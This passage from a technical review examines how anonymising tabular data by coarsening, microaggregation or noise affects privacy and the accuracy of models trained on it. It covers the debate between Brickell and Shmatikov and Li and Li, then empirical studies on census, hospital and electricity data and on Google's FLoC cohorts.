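Noise on the original records would need a scale of B/ε, so averaging reduces the noise only if m is greater than √n. For a table of 10,000 people, the groups must have more than 100 people each. Groups of 1,000 reduce the noise to a hundredth of what the original records would need, but leave only ten different records.

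Sánchez and colleagues avoid this limit by sorting and averaging each column separately. Within a single column, the group averages cannot all change by a large amount at once. The two averages in the example moved by 20 in total, which is the person's change of 60 divided by the group size of 3. The same holds for any number of groups, so the total change in one column is at most that column's range divided by m, however many records the table has. The noise then depends on the number of columns, because each column uses part of the privacy budget. On two reference datasets, the method preserved the distributions of the attributes much better than the 2014 version. Sorting the columns separately does not give m-anonymity across columns, so the protection has to come from the noise.

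*Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy*, by Soria-Comas, Sánchez and colleagues, relaxes the guarantee instead. Individual differential privacy compares the actual dataset only with those that differ from it in one record, whereas the standard definition covers every possible pair of datasets that differ in one record. The data holder can therefore scale the noise to how much one record could change the real averages, which is usually far less than the worst case. Soria-Comas and colleagues report that this allows a small ε without significantly reducing the accuracy of later analyses. However, the same ε is a weaker guarantee under this definition than under the standard one, so ε values are not directly comparable between the two.

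## The dispute over whether anonymised tables are worth learning from

Instead of grouping records or adding noise, a data holder can hide sensitive values more simply by publishing the quasi-identifiers in one table and the sensitive attribute in another, with nothing to link their rows. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, compared anonymised tables with this option and found that small gains in privacy "require almost complete destruction of the data-mining utility". Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, replied that the comparison was unsound. Each paper is right about part of the problem, and much depends on whether a model predicts the sensitive attribute or uses it to predict something else.

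### Separate tables as the baseline

Brickell and Shmatikov call the separate release "trivial sanitization". An attacker who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers learns nothing from it except how common each sensitive value is overall. If 90% of the patients have cancer, she can be 90% sure that any given patient has it, but she could learn that from any release that leaves the sensitive column intact.

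The only reason to publish quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes together is to let researchers use the relationships between them. Brickell and Shmatikov therefore measured how much the researcher and the attacker each gain from having both. The researcher's gain is the accuracy of a model trained on the anonymised table, minus the best accuracy possible when either the quasi-identifiers or the sensitive attribute is removed. The attacker's gain is how much better she guesses people's sensitive values once she can look up their groups. The researcher can also use the table's neutral attributes, which are neither sensitive nor quasi-identifiers and which the attacker does not know.

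### A bound on what the groups reveal

Let p_s be the share of people in the whole table who have the sensitive value s, and p_js the share in group j. Brickell and Shmatikov call a table δ-disclosure private if, for every group and every value,

|log(p_js / p_s)| < δ.

Suppose 20% of the patients in a table have a disease, and the table has two equally large groups with rates of 30% and 10%. The largest log ratio is |ln(0.1/0.2)| = 0.69, so the table meets the condition for δ = 0.7 but not for δ = 0.6. t-closeness also compares each group with the whole table, but usually by differences instead of ratios. A group in which nobody had the disease would differ from the table by only 20 percentage points but would fail the ratio condition at any δ, because an attacker could rule the disease out. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez note that when the ratios stay within a factor of e^ε, what an attacker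 learns about the sensitive attribute satisfies differential privacy with that ε.

Brickell and Shmatikov proved that the condition also limits how well the groups predict the sensitive attribute. Their measure is information gain, the drop in the attribute's entropy once the group is known. If w_j is group j's share of the records, then

Gain = −Σ_s p_s log p_s + Σ_j w_j Σ_s p_js log p_js.

Each overall share is a weighted average of the group shares, p_s = Σ_j w_j p_js. Substituting this for the first p_s, the one outside the logarithm, combines the two sums:

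Gain = Σ_j w_j Σ_s p_js log(p_js / p_s).

The right side is an average of the log ratios, because the weights w_j p_js add up to 1. Every log ratio is below δ, so the average is too, and Gain < δ.

The bound is loose because positive and negative log ratios partly cancel. In the example with two groups, the gain is only 0.03. The δ condition is stricter than a limit on the gain because it applies to every group, while an average can be low even when one group is badly exposed.

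Many decision-tree methods choose their splits by information gain, which here measures how much age and postcode reveal about the disease. A researcher predicting the disease from those features is therefore attempting the same thing as the attacker. If the model has no other inputs, no method of anonymisation can allow learning and prevent disclosure, because they are the same quantity. Brickell and Shmatikov point out that some earlier work had required both. Iyengar's method favoured groups with uniform outcomes, whereas l-diversity requires varied ones.

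### The experiments on the Adult data

Brickell and Shmatikov used 45,222 records from Adult, a census dataset. They coarsened them with the version of Mondrian that picks cuts by information gain, which they extended to enforce l-diversity, t-closeness and their own condition. They then trained decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes classifiers and tested them by ten-fold cross-validation. Each set-up had only three quasi-identifiers, which makes the attacker's task harder and requires less coarsening. The baseline accuracies were:

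| | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-identifiers | Age, occupation, education | Age, sex, race |
| Sensitive attribute | Marital status | Occupation |
| Attacker predicts the sensitive attribute | 46.6% | 13.3% |
| Researcher predicts the sensitive attribute | 58.3% | 30.2% |
| Researcher predicts another outcome | 80.7% (salary) | 69.3% (marital status) |

When the researcher predicted the sensitive attribute, publishing coarsened quasi-identifiers helped the attacker much more than the researcher. When the researcher predicted marital status in the second set-up, the anonymised tables gave lower accuracy than leaving out occupation did. Brickell and Shmatikov also repeated an earlier experiment in which anonymised Adult data had been more useful than the same data without sensitive attributes. They found that the anonymised data were not significantly more useful than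 a table without quasi-identifiers.

For the second set-up, they also reported how much the attacker gained from different releases. The last column gives the shift in her beliefs, averaged over everyone in the table. The shift is half the sum of the differences between the group's shares and the overall shares.

| Release | Attacker's gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
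| Original table | 10.3 | 0.249 |
| m = 10 | 9.6 | 0.233 |
| m = 1,000 | 8.9 | 0.213 |
| l-diversity, l = 10 | 4.0 | 0.122 |
| t-closeness, t = 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.121 |
| δ = 1 | 3.3 | 0.094 |
| No quasi-identifiers | 0 | 0 |

Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that m-anonymity brought "no privacy improvement whatsoever" on these data. They also wrote that l-diversity substantially limits the attacker only when it removes the quasi-identifiers completely. However, the attacker's gain had already fallen by more than half at l = 10.

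The researcher had little to gain in these tests, even from the original data. In a preliminary check, adding age, sex and race raised a decision tree's accuracy on occupation from 30.0% to 32.2%. The attacker could gain 10 points from the same columns. For marital status, accuracy with the original table was 69.5%, only 0.2 points above the baseline. Brickell and Shmatikov had rejected salary as a test for this set-up because age, sex and race improved its prediction by only 0.4 points. By that standard, the marital status test was no more informative. The researcher could gain more from the salary test in the first set-up, about 2 points, since a decision tree with every column reached 82.8%.

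### Li and Li's objections

Li and Li argue that the result for the sensitive attribute follows from the set-up. If the attacker and the researcher have the same prior knowledge and methods, and a given fact matters equally to both, their gains are equal by definition. In Brickell and Shmatikov's set-up, the gains differ because only the researcher has the neutral attributes. These already predict occupation fairly well, so the researcher has less left to learn from the quasi-identifiers, while the attacker starts with almost no information. If the attacker also knew the neutral attributes, the attacker's baseline would be higher and the two gains would be equal.

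This objection is convincing for models that predict the sensitive attribute, as the gap between 2 and 10 points illustrates. It doesn't apply to the tests with a different outcome, where the attacker and the researcher are predicting different things.

Li and Li also argue that the same fact can matter differently for privacy and for utility. A table showing that half the people near a small town get cancer could harm residents who apply for insurance, but it could also lead investigators to a source of pollution. If a group contains just two records, one of them a cancer patient's, an attacker still learns that someone has a 50% chance of having cancer, but a researcher learns nothing useful, because the benefit of a finding depends on how many people it describes.

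Li and Li add that privacy has to hold for each person separately, while benefits add up across findings and reach people who are not in the data, so an average can understate the harm. When AOL published its users' search logs, reporters identified one user, and the company withdrew the data and dismissed two employees. Li and Li are stricter on this point than Brickell and Shmatikov, whose figures for the attacker are averages.

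Finally, Li and Li argue that a false belief about someone can still harm that person, while a false finding is of no use to a researcher. They therefore measure privacy loss relative to the table without quasi-identifiers, and utility loss relative to the original table. Privacy and utility then lack the common scale that Brickell and Shmatikov needed to compare them.

### Risk and return

Li and Li replace subtraction with a method from investment theory. An investor can't subtract risk from return, so the method is to discard any portfolio with more risk and less return than another. The remaining portfolios form the efficient frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much risk the investor will accept. A data holder can likewise plot each candidate table by its privacy loss and utility loss, and discard any that is worse on both than another table.

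Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions P and Q:

JS(Q, P) = ½ Σ q log(q/r) + ½ Σ p log(p/r), where r = (p + q)/2.

The divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no values in common. Li and Li define the privacy loss as the largest divergence between any group's sensitive values and those of the whole table. For the utility loss, they take every subpopulation, such as men over 40, that makes up at least 5% of the records. They estimate its distribution of sensitive values from the anonymised table, compare it with the true one and average the divergences.

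The experiment used the Adult dataset, with occupation as the sensitive attribute and six quasi-identifiers. The Mondrian algorithm enforced each of four conditions (m-anonymity, l-diversity, t-closeness and δ-disclosure privacy) at eight levels of strictness. Removing all quasi-identifiers gave a utility loss of 0.05. Every anonymised table had a utility loss below 0.04, and many were below 0.02. Even with m = 5,000, which allows at most nine groups, the utility loss was 0.029 and the privacy loss was 0.086. For comparison, revealing someone's exact occupation gives a privacy loss between 0.49 and 0.69, depending on how common the occupation is.

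t-closeness gave the best combinations of the two losses. The δ condition did poorly because it must hold for all 14 occupations in every group. For δ below 1, Mondrian could not split the table at all. Li and Li also tried leaving the quasi-identifiers exact and shuffling the occupations within each group, which preserved considerably more utility than coarsening. Exact quasi-identifiers do, however, let an outsider see who is in the table.

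These results show that anonymised tables can describe large groups of people better than separate tables can. They do not show that a model trained on anonymised tables predicts better, because Li and Li did not include classification. They excluded it because limiting what an attacker can infer about the sensitive attribute also limits a classifier, a point they credit to Brickell and Shmatikov's analysis. The two papers therefore largely agree about predicting the sensitive attribute itself.

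*The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, by Rastogi, Suciu and Hong, gives formal support to Li and Li's distinction between individuals and aggregates. They proved that a data holder can hide individual records and still allow accurate counts, provided that attackers know little about each record beforehand. Their method deletes some records at random and adds invented ones. The error in a count is typically on the order of √n, or about a hundred for 10,000 records. They also proved that no method can do both against attackers with enough prior knowledge.

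### Inferences about people outside the table

At m = 1,000, the attacker gains 8.9 points by learning which jobs are common among people of a certain age, sex and race. Each group has at least a thousand people, so one person's record has almost no effect on the distribution of occupations. The attacker could apply what she learned equally well to someone who was never in the table.

Clifton and Tassa, in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, argue that inferring a sensitive attribute from an anonymised table is a breach only if the inference works significantly better on people in the table than on others. They cite an experiment by Last and colleagues, who trained a classifier on m-anonymous and l-diverse data and found almost the same accuracy for both groups. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, found the same under differential privacy when he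 built a naive Bayes classifier from noisy counts of the Adult data. It predicted occupation and marital status about as accurately for people he had held out as for those he had included. By Brickell and Shmatikov's measure, these differentially private counts would also disclose sensitive attributes.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, propose a different baseline, which is the best prediction anyone could make from the original data with the target's record removed. If 98% of construction workers are men, guessing that a particular one is a man doesn't invade his privacy, even if only half the people in the table are men. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In a study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin, an attack appeared to do 22% better than guessing from the overall distribution, but it did only 3% better on patients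 in the training data than on others.

Francis and Wagner also agree with Li and Li that averages are not enough to measure privacy risk. Some attacks fail on most people but succeed almost every time on a few, so Francis and Wagner propose a measure that accounts for how many people an attacker can target with confidence. In their experiments with moderately anonymised data, it identified a risk in over a quarter of the attacks that an earlier measure had rated safe.

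Cormode does not think this settles the matter. If an insurer correctly guesses a person's illness, that person gains little from knowing that the insurer learned the pattern from other people's records. If the insurer could not have found the pattern without the release, the release contributed to the harm. Brickell and Shmatikov's measure includes this harm, and Francis and Wagner's leaves it out. Wu (2013), in *Defining Privacy and Utility in Data Sets*, traces many of the field's apparent contradictions to such differences in definition. Francis and Wagner's baseline is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to join a dataset, but a data holder deciding whether to publish also has to consider what the release reveals about everyone else.

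### When the sensitive attribute is an input

The bound on information gain covers only predictions of the sensitive attribute, so it doesn't limit a model that uses, say, income and age to predict spending. Coarsening removes detail from the quasi-identifiers but leaves the sensitive attribute and other outcomes unchanged, so the link between those columns remains. Brickell and Shmatikov wrote that breaking the link between the quasi-identifiers and the sensitive attribute also destroys the link between the sensitive attribute and other outcomes, which cannot be literally true of coarsening.

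Brickell and Shmatikov themselves constructed a case with full privacy and full accuracy, using three coin flips per person. The quasi-identifiers are the first and second flips, the sensitive attribute is the second and third flips together, and the outcome is whether the first and third differ. If the data holder deletes the second flip from the quasi-identifiers, the first reveals nothing about the sensitive attribute. A researcher can still work out the outcome exactly by combining the first flip with the sensitive attribute, although neither helps alone. Brickell and Shmatikov doubted that such cases are common in real data.

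In a less contrived case, an outcome is the sum of an age effect, the effect of a sensitive yes-or-no attribute and noise, each with a variance of 1. Half of the 1,000 people have the attribute, and it is unrelated to age. If their ages are evenly spread and the data holder sorts them into ten age bands of 100, the bands keep 99% of the variation in age. A model with both columns has a prediction risk of about 1.01, compared with about 2 if either column is missing. The attacker's accuracy rises from 50% to about 54%, and only because the shares in each band vary by chance. Anonymising the table works well here because both columns help to predict the outcome, but neither helps much to predict the other.

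Real attributes are usually related, so most tables will fall between this example and the Adult results. Brickell and Shmatikov left open whether any real dataset allows a worthwhile gain in accuracy without serious disclosure. Their tests with other outcomes could hardly settle the question, because accuracy could improve by at most about 2 points. Most later classifier comparisons don't settle it either, because they use the original data as their baseline.

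Their demand for a trivial baseline is still sound, and it also applies to look-alike clustering, where the simplest baseline is to delete the sensitive features. In the earlier example of a bank with 1,000 customers and 500 features, deleting them would raise the limiting risk from 2.56 to at least 2.86, so the averages do improve predictions at the alignment assumed there. A data holder who finds no such advantage on real data can delete the sensitive columns and give the learner no information about them.

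## Accuracy measured on real datasets

In experiments on real data, some models lost no accuracy after anonymisation, while others did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. Nearly all of these experiments altered only the quasi-identifiers, so they test coarsening and microaggregation more directly than look-alike clustering. Javanmard and Mirrokni tried look-alike clustering only on simulated data.

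### Groups of up to 100

In 2021, Slijepčević and colleagues anonymised four datasets with minimum group sizes from 2 to 100. They used Mondrian, Optimal Lattice Anonymization, nearest-neighbour grouping and a top-down method that repeatedly splits a group around two very different records. They then trained four kinds of classifier on each version of the data. Two of these, random forests and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The others were a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the ten most similar training cases.

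The test inputs were as coarse as the training inputs. The team also deleted every column except the quasi-identifiers and the outcome, so no model could make up for a coarsened column by using an exact one. Most data holders would release more columns than that, which makes this a hard test. The F1 scores with Mondrian changed as follows:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Change as m rises to 100 |
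|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Almost none |
| California housing | 20,640 | Position relative to the ocean | Moderate decline, then a drop of up to 17% at m = 79 |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | No method, short-term or long-term | Gradual decline |
| Mammography | 830 | Malignant or benign | Moderate decline, then losses of 18–58% from m = 59 |

Accuracy dropped on the California data because Mondrian removed latitude completely from every group at m = 79, after keeping some information about it up to m = 78. The number of groups also fell from 143 to 85. Latitude was one of the most direct clues to the outcome, which was whether homes were inland or near the ocean. Fixed levels of coarsening make such sudden losses possible because the last step removes even the broad range that remained. Group averages have no such step, so their detail should fade more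 gradually.

The mammography dataset is small, so few groups remained at high m. Mondrian produced three groups at m = 62 and two at m = 72. The nearest-neighbour classifier then did no better than always predicting the more common diagnosis.

Optimal Lattice Anonymization gave the least stable results, because it coarsens whole columns at once and often switched to a different combination of levels when m rose by one. Its scores on the mammography data fell by 18–47% between m = 8 and m = 26, and on the California data most classifiers' scores dropped sharply at m = 12. Slijepčević and colleagues preferred Mondrian and concluded that for some datasets the loss stays acceptable even at m = 100, far above the values in common use.

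### Rising accuracy

In a few cases, accuracy rose with m. On the California data, with groups formed by nearest-neighbour grouping or the top-down method, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy rose until m reached about 20, then declined. Slijepčević and colleagues suggest that the groups happened to match the classes, making the classes easier to tell apart, but they regard these results as outliers.

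The test design may also have contributed to the improvement. The records were grouped before they were split into training and test sets, so a test case has exactly the same feature values as the training cases in its group. In a group of 20, about 14 members are training cases, enough to supply all ten of the classifier's votes. In a group of three, most of the votes come from other groups. The classifier may have improved because larger groups suited its fixed setting of ten neighbours, and a different setting might have worked equally well on the original data.

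Another rise in accuracy came from the format of the data. In early trials on Adult, the team gave each age range its own yes-or-no column. At small m there were so many ranges that the classifiers performed badly, and they improved as larger groups reduced the number of ranges. The team solved the problem by replacing each range with its midpoint.

Neither case is evidence for the gain that Javanmard and Mirrokni derived. That gain requires the number of features to be close to or greater than the number of training records, and these datasets have hundreds or thousands of records and at most eight quasi-identifiers.

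### Conflicting results for microaggregation

Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues reported in 2018 that microaggregation has no significant effect on classification. They trained models on averaged records from two real and two artificial datasets, all with yes-or-no outcomes, and tested them on original records. On Adult, accuracy was close to the original data's 84.6% at the smallest m and fell steadily as m grew.

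Slijepčević and colleagues used the same six quasi-identifiers and a publicly available version of MDAV, but got a very different result. Accuracy fell rapidly over the first 20 values of m and settled near the accuracy of always predicting the more common income class. They did not have the earlier study's code or full settings, and they call for a shared test bed for comparing all methods under the same conditions.

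Lost detail alone can hardly explain such a large drop in accuracy. At m = 20, Adult can be divided into about 2,260 groups, and Mondrian preserved most of the accuracy even though it treated the same columns more coarsely. The two studies also used different test data. Exact test values can help a model trained on averages, as they did for the bank's regression line, but probably not by this much. The software or its handling of categories is a more likely cause, although Slijepčević and colleagues got similar results when they converted the categories to numbers.

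More recent results by Wei and colleagues are closer to those of 2018. They applied an established microaggregation algorithm to four columns of Adult (age, sex, race and marital status) and left the others exact. They also tried their own method, which searches for groups that lose little detail while keeping the sensitive values in each group varied. At its strictest setting, it divided all 45,222 people into four groups. Wei and colleagues trained and tested six kinds of model on the anonymised data and averaged the F1 scores over 100 runs:

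| Model | Original data | Microaggregation, m = 20 | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.660 |
| Decision tree | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.618 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.418 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | 0.405 | 0.408 | 0.400 |
| Neural network | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| Support vector machine | 0.276 | 0.274 | 0.275 |

No score changed by more than 0.02, although the four groups had an average of about 11,000 members. But about a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a high income for everyone would score about 0.40. On the original data, the neural network and the support vector machine scored less than that, and logistic regression and naive Bayes scored barely more. These four models had learned so little that they had little accuracy to lose. Only the results for the two tree-based models are informative, and the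 larger drop was in the random forest, which had learned the most.

The same problem affects the second dataset, on German credit applicants, where the scores again hardly changed. Of the 1,000 applicants, 700 are good risks, so a model that called everyone a good risk would score 0.82. The six models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the original data.

Their method also does not always meet the minimum group size, because it treats the minimum as a penalty to balance against other aims. With m = 20 and 100 groups, 103 people in Adult ended up in groups smaller than 20, so some of the accuracy at that setting comes from weaker anonymity than m = 20 implies. The version with four groups does not have this problem.

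### Hospital data

Wei, Benson and Capan (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*, studied a task closer to a real data release. They used the records of 119,871 patients from two American hospitals to predict which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 3,851 did, so for the models they selected five comparable patients without sepsis for each one with it. They replaced the values of six of the 106 variables (age, gender, race, ethnicity, number of visits and length of stay) with group averages.

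They again trained and tested six kinds of model on anonymised data. For most models, precision and recall changed by less than 2% compared with the original data. The neural network's precision, for example, fell by about 1%, and its recall stayed almost the same. The support vector machine changed more, gaining about 3% in precision and losing about 5% in recall.

The loss of accuracy was likely to be small on this task because a hundred variables stayed exact, including past illnesses and the other diagnoses recorded at the end of the stay. These probably predict sepsis far better than a patient's exact age does. The result is reassuring for a hospital that releases similarly rich records, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be when the averaged columns are the main predictors.

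The same study compared averaging with deletion. Depending on the measure of risk, between 12% and 47% of patients were especially exposed to privacy attacks. When the team deleted such patients' records and left the remaining data exact, the random forest's recall fell from 0.60 to 0.35. Part of this fall may come from testing on a different population, since sepsis was more common among the deleted patients, but the contrast with averaging is still large. Samarati and Sweeney preferred deletion, assuming that only a few unusual records would need it.

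Im, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility*, studied a much smaller dataset of 1,155 patients whom other hospitals had transferred to an emergency department in Seoul. For 94% of them, the combination of sending hospital and diagnosis was unique. The team produced 19 anonymised versions with m = 3 and further conditions on sensitive values, and used logistic regression to predict whether a patient would stay longer than six hours. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen long-stay patient above a randomly chosen short-stay patient.

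The AUC ranged from 0.695 to 0.787. Only two versions had a significantly lower AUC than the original data, and both had lost six of the 13 predictors. However, several other versions had lost more than half of the patients, and the strictest kept only 396. With so few patients, only a large difference would be statistically significant. Im and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the figures may reflect how well each model fitted its own anonymised data more than how well it would predict for new patients.

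The model also recorded age only as under 60 or 60 and older, and the sending hospital's location only as Seoul or elsewhere, so coarse categories could supply much of the information it required. The coefficients were less stable than the AUC. In one version, cancer and respiratory disease stopped being significant predictors of a long stay, and injury became one. A hospital studying why patients stay long could therefore have reached a different conclusion from data that predicted about as well.

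### Averaged outcomes that look easier to predict

*Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* (Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues, September 2026) shows how evaluating a model on averaged outcomes can go wrong. The researchers anonymised 719,387 stays at the University Hospital in Mannheim with m = 5, 10 and 15. They treated both diagnosis and length of stay as quasi-identifiers, blanking out rare diagnoses and replacing lengths of stay with group averages.

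Kamdje Wabo and colleagues tested whether a statistical model would still find the same relationship between diagnosis and length of stay after anonymisation. The ranking of diagnoses changed little, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the original and anonymised orders. But diagnosis explained 83% of the variation in length of stay at m = 5, up from 29% in the original data. The researchers attribute this increase to averaging, which removed most of the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. The standard deviation of the stays fell from 9.7 days to about 3.3.

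The figures suggest that each remaining diagnosis code formed its own group, in which everyone was assigned the same length of stay. That would explain why the distribution of stays changed almost as much at m = 5 as at m = 15. Common diagnoses had far more than 15 patients, so a higher m affected only the rare ones. Such grouping would also make diagnosis appear to determine length of stay almost completely.

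A model can therefore look much more accurate on anonymised test data than it would be for real patients. This risk is greatest when the test outcomes are averages, but most of the studies above changed only the inputs and kept the outcomes exact.

The data also lost many rare diagnoses. At m = 5, the number of different diagnosis codes fell from 7,715 to 4,814, even though the team had to blank out fewer than 1% of the stays. The anonymisation software's measure of information loss did not reflect any of these changes.

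### Electricity forecasts

Delgado Fernandez, Potenciano Menci and Magitteri (2025), in *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles*, report that beyond a group size of m = 15, more anonymity is "basically a free lunch". They used MDAV to group 1,000 London households by their half-hourly electricity use in 2013, with group sizes from 2 to 1,000. They trained eleven forecasting methods, including six neural networks, on each group's average use. The models forecast each group's use for the next day from its past averages, so the inputs at test time were also anonymised.

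Forecasts often improved as the groups grew. The neural network N-BEATS had an average error of 38.9 kilowatt-hours per half-hour when it forecast each household separately, and 8.7 with groups of 50. The boosted-tree methods were more stable and had their lowest errors at an average group size of around 45.

These errors, however, are in the forecast total for all 1,000 households, which Delgado Fernandez and colleagues calculated by multiplying each group's forecast by the group size and adding the results. Averaging removes individual habits, such as the time when one family runs its washing machine, but leaves the total unchanged. At m = 1,000, the single remaining series is the total divided by 1,000. As m increases, the task therefore gets closer to forecasting a smooth total directly.

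One of their own results supports this explanation. The simplest method, which predicts that each half-hour will repeat the value from the day before, had the same error at every m, because the previous day's values add up to the same total however the households are grouped. Only methods that learn patterns improved, and these can mistake the irregular behaviour of single households for a trend. A supplier with the original data could avoid this problem by adding up the households before training.

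The "free lunch" refers to the levelling off of measured information loss and volatility above m = 15. By then, averaging has already removed most of the detail about individual households, so larger groups remove little more. This helps a supplier who only needs the total, but it gives no reason to expect accurate forecasts for a single household, which the study did not test. The forecasts covered only five days, and the study compared many combinations of methods and group sizes, so the lowest errors may be partly due to luck.

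### Google's browser cohorts

The largest public trial of grouping for prediction took place in Google's Chrome browser in 2021. Advertisers had long used third-party cookies to follow people between websites and predict their interests. Google proposed replacing these cookies with Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC). Each browser turned the list of sites visited in the past week into a short code, with similar lists getting similar codes. Google combined neighbouring codes into cohorts of at least 2,000 people, and websites could see only the cohort's number. As in look-alike clustering, an advertiser would treat everyone in a cohort alike.

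Google announced in January 2021 that advertisers could expect at least 95% as many conversions (purchases or other desired actions) per dollar as with cookies. The figure came from Google's own tests and applied to certain types of audience. Conversions also depend on factors such as the page where an advert appears, so the figure does not show that the cohorts preserved 95% of what cookies reveal about a person's interests. An earlier Google paper, *Evaluation of Cohort Algorithms for the FLoC API* (2020), reported 350% higher recall and 70% higher precision than with random cohorts, which are a weak baseline because they contain almost no information about anyone's interests.

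Critics of FLoC concentrated on privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2021 that cohort numbers would make it easier to recognise individual browsers. In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on the Web* (2022), Berke and Calacci tested a similar concern by running a version of FLoC on a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices. A cohort number changes as someone's browsing changes, and a website can record the sequence. More than half of the devices had a unique sequence after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four. A minimum of 2,000 people per cohort protects a single release, but few people share the same cohorts over several weeks.

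Google abandoned FLoC in January 2022 in favour of Topics, which gave advertisers a few broad interests for each user. It later decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, and in October 2025 it announced the end of Topics.

### What a small loss depends on

Accuracy depends at least as much on the remaining columns as on the size of the groups. Adult, for example, has a family relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which largely reveals a person's marital status and sex. Wei and colleagues left that column exact, and the random forest's F1 score fell by only 0.02 with four groups. The decision tree relied less on the averaged columns than before, but its score barely changed. In the 2021 comparison, which excluded the relationship column, the largest drop with Optimal Lattice Anonymization came at m = 85, when the algorithm removed marital status completely.

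Accuracy also depends on the choice of model. In the experiments by Slijepčević and colleagues, random forests and XGBoost were generally the most accurate and kept their accuracy best as m rose. Both use decision trees, which divide people by thresholds, such as north or south of a certain latitude, and can still do so when many people share the same value. On the California data, the linear support vector machine failed on most of the anonymised versions. Its flat boundary cannot follow an irregular coastline, even with exact coordinates. But tree-based models don't always lose the least accuracy. A model that makes good use of detail can lose more than a poor one and still predict better, as the random forest did on Adult.

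A high m restricts large datasets less because they can still form many groups, each with enough records to show how common the outcome is. At m = 59, Adult can form at most 766 groups and the mammography data at most 14, so the restriction is mild for Adult but severe for the mammography data. Strict limits can reduce usefulness even with a few thousand records. *The Costs of Anonymization*, which uses data on 5,217 people in a German study of chronic kidney disease, reports that usefulness declined faster at the strictest limits on the risk of re-identification.

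More groups do not always improve accuracy. When m went from 58 to 59 on the mammography data, Mondrian produced seven groups instead of five, but accuracy fell. Mondrian kept more detail about age but removed all information about the shape of the lump, so more of the groups contained both malignant and benign cases. Overall measures of lost detail can miss such a change because they count every column equally. *Assessing the Price in Data utility of k-Anonymous Microaggregation* (2019) makes this argument against squared error and measures the loss in classification accuracy instead.

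Using the outcome to form groups also reduces the loss, as Daga and Ramu's target-driven splits did. The method in *Preserving empirical data utility in k-anonymous microaggregation via linear discriminant analysis* (2020) finds the direction in which the classes differ most and stretches the data in that direction before grouping, which moves people on opposite sides of the class boundary farther apart. The resulting groups are thin across the boundary and wide along it, and they preserved accuracy on several standard datasets.

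Such groups conflict with l-diversity if the outcome is sensitive. *An Open Source Python Library for Anonymizing Sensitive Data* describes trying to give every group in a stroke dataset at least one person with a stroke and one without. The software could not do this even when allowed to delete up to 95% of the records. The paper's further claim that groups with both outcomes would be poorly suited to predicting strokes is too strong. A group with a 30% stroke rate and one with a 2% rate each contain both outcomes, and they still help a model distinguish high risk from low.

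People who know the subject could also decide which columns to protect from coarsening. Gajavalli (2025) tested this in *Human-Centered Interactive Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, using the Adult dataset and group sizes from 5 to 200. The algorithm either weighted all columns equally, used weights that participants set with sliders, or inferred weights from participants' decisions about which group a record should join. Gajavalli averaged the results of four classifiers for three outcomes but did not state whether the test inputs were anonymised.

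The sliders worked best for predicting marital status, probably because participants recognised that the relationship column was closely connected to it. For education, the sliders usually did better than the inferred weights, but equal weights were best at high m. For income, equal weights were usually best, and Gajavalli suspects that participants relied on stereotypes about gender and race. The paper's conclusion that interactive grouping outperformed the alternatives therefore does not match its results. The interactive part used only 500 records, so the algorithm had few similar people to group and had to coarsen the data heavily from the start.

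## Which people lose the most accuracy

When anonymisation reduces accuracy, people with rare characteristics tend to lose the most. People with common characteristics can share a group with others much like them, so the group's average describes them well. People with rare characteristics have to share a group with people less like them, or the data holder deletes their records. A small average loss of accuracy can therefore include a large loss for a few people.

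### A minority smaller than the minimum group size

Suppose the bank has 100 customers. Ninety-five of them earn 40,000 a year and spend 2,000 a month, and the other five earn 80,000 and spend 4,000. With m = 10, the five high earners are too few to form their own group. The grouping that loses the least detail puts them with five of the lower earners and replaces all ten incomes with their average, 60,000. The remaining 90 customers keep their exact income of 40,000.

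In general, if a minority has q members and q is less than m, averaging moves their value at least 1 − q/m of the way towards the majority's. In this example, it moves halfway. With m = 50, it would move 90% of the way, and the five would appear to earn 44.

The effect on predictions depends on the model and on the data for new customers. Spending in the training data stays exact in every row of this table:

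| Model | Training incomes | New incomes | Average error, minority | Average error, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Averaged | Averaged | 10 | 0.5 |
| Straight line | Averaged | Exact | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree | Averaged | Exact | 10 | 0 |
| Decision tree | Minority deleted | Exact | 20 | 0 |

The relationship between income and spending is the same for everyone, so the straight line extends beyond the group averages and predicts correctly from exact incomes. The decision tree learns only that people with incomes above about 50 spend 30 on average, so it predicts 30 for a new customer who earns 80. New customers who earn 40 are below the threshold and get correct predictions, so all the error is for the minority who earn 80. The tree's average error over all 100 customers is only 0.5.

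If spending also includes noise with variance σ², even the straight line becomes less reliable for the minority. Averaging makes the estimated slope less precise, which adds the most error for people far from the overall mean. The estimation error for people who earn 80 rises from 0.20σ² to 0.41σ², while for people who earn 40 it stays at about 0.01σ².

### Measuring gaps between groups

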